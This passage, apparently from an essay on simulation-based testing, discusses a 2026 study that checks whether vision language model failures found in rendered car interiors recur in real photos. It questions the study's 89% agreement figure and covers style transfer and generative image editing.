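Real images are a stronger check than another simulator, and some scenes are easy to rebuild physically. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (Sorokin and Friedl, 2026) tests systems that monitor a car's interior and report, for example, whether the driver is wearing a seat belt. Its tool, ISU-Test, renders the interior and searches for combinations of people, objects and lighting that the system describes wrongly.

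To see whether the results held in reality, the researchers randomly chose 53 rendered scenes from passed and failed tests of a BMW prototype and recreated them in a real vehicle. Three people took turns as the driver, with real phones, cans and a baby seat, and a doll as the baby. The work took up to six hours. Three other people then compared the images, and for each of the 53 pairs, a majority judged that both images showed the same scene.

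The prototype then processed each image three times, and the researchers took its most frequent answer for each of 12 features. Its answers were either right in both images or wrong in both for 89% of the features. Sorokin and Friedl conclude that failures found in simulation largely transfer to real settings, but the 89% is not evidence of this because, like the match rate in the first Donkey Car study, it includes features that were right in both images. It could be this high even if no failure had recurred. The useful figure would be the share of errors on rendered images that also occurred on the real ones.

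The disagreements show where appearance mattered. Answers about the driver's expression, the driver's gender and whether there was a phone disagreed only 2% of the time. The prototype had more trouble with luggage partly hidden behind the seats and with a seat belt over a black shirt. The researchers suggest that it may overlook a black belt in the rendered image because the colours are so similar. In a real camera image, differences in texture or the light on the belt might distinguish it from the shirt, much as such cues might distinguish a real shadow from a lane marking.

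They also tried restyling the rendered images with neural style transfer, which raised agreement by 2.6%, or about 17 of the 636 features compared if the figure is in percentage points. They suggest that some objects that are hard to detect in real images also became hard to detect after restyling. If so, translation reproduced real failures that the raw renderings missed. Newer generative editors did worse in preliminary trials, sometimes moving the driver's arms or changing the camera's viewpoint. A mistake on such an image may come from the altered scene, so the researchers did not add these editors to ISU-Test.
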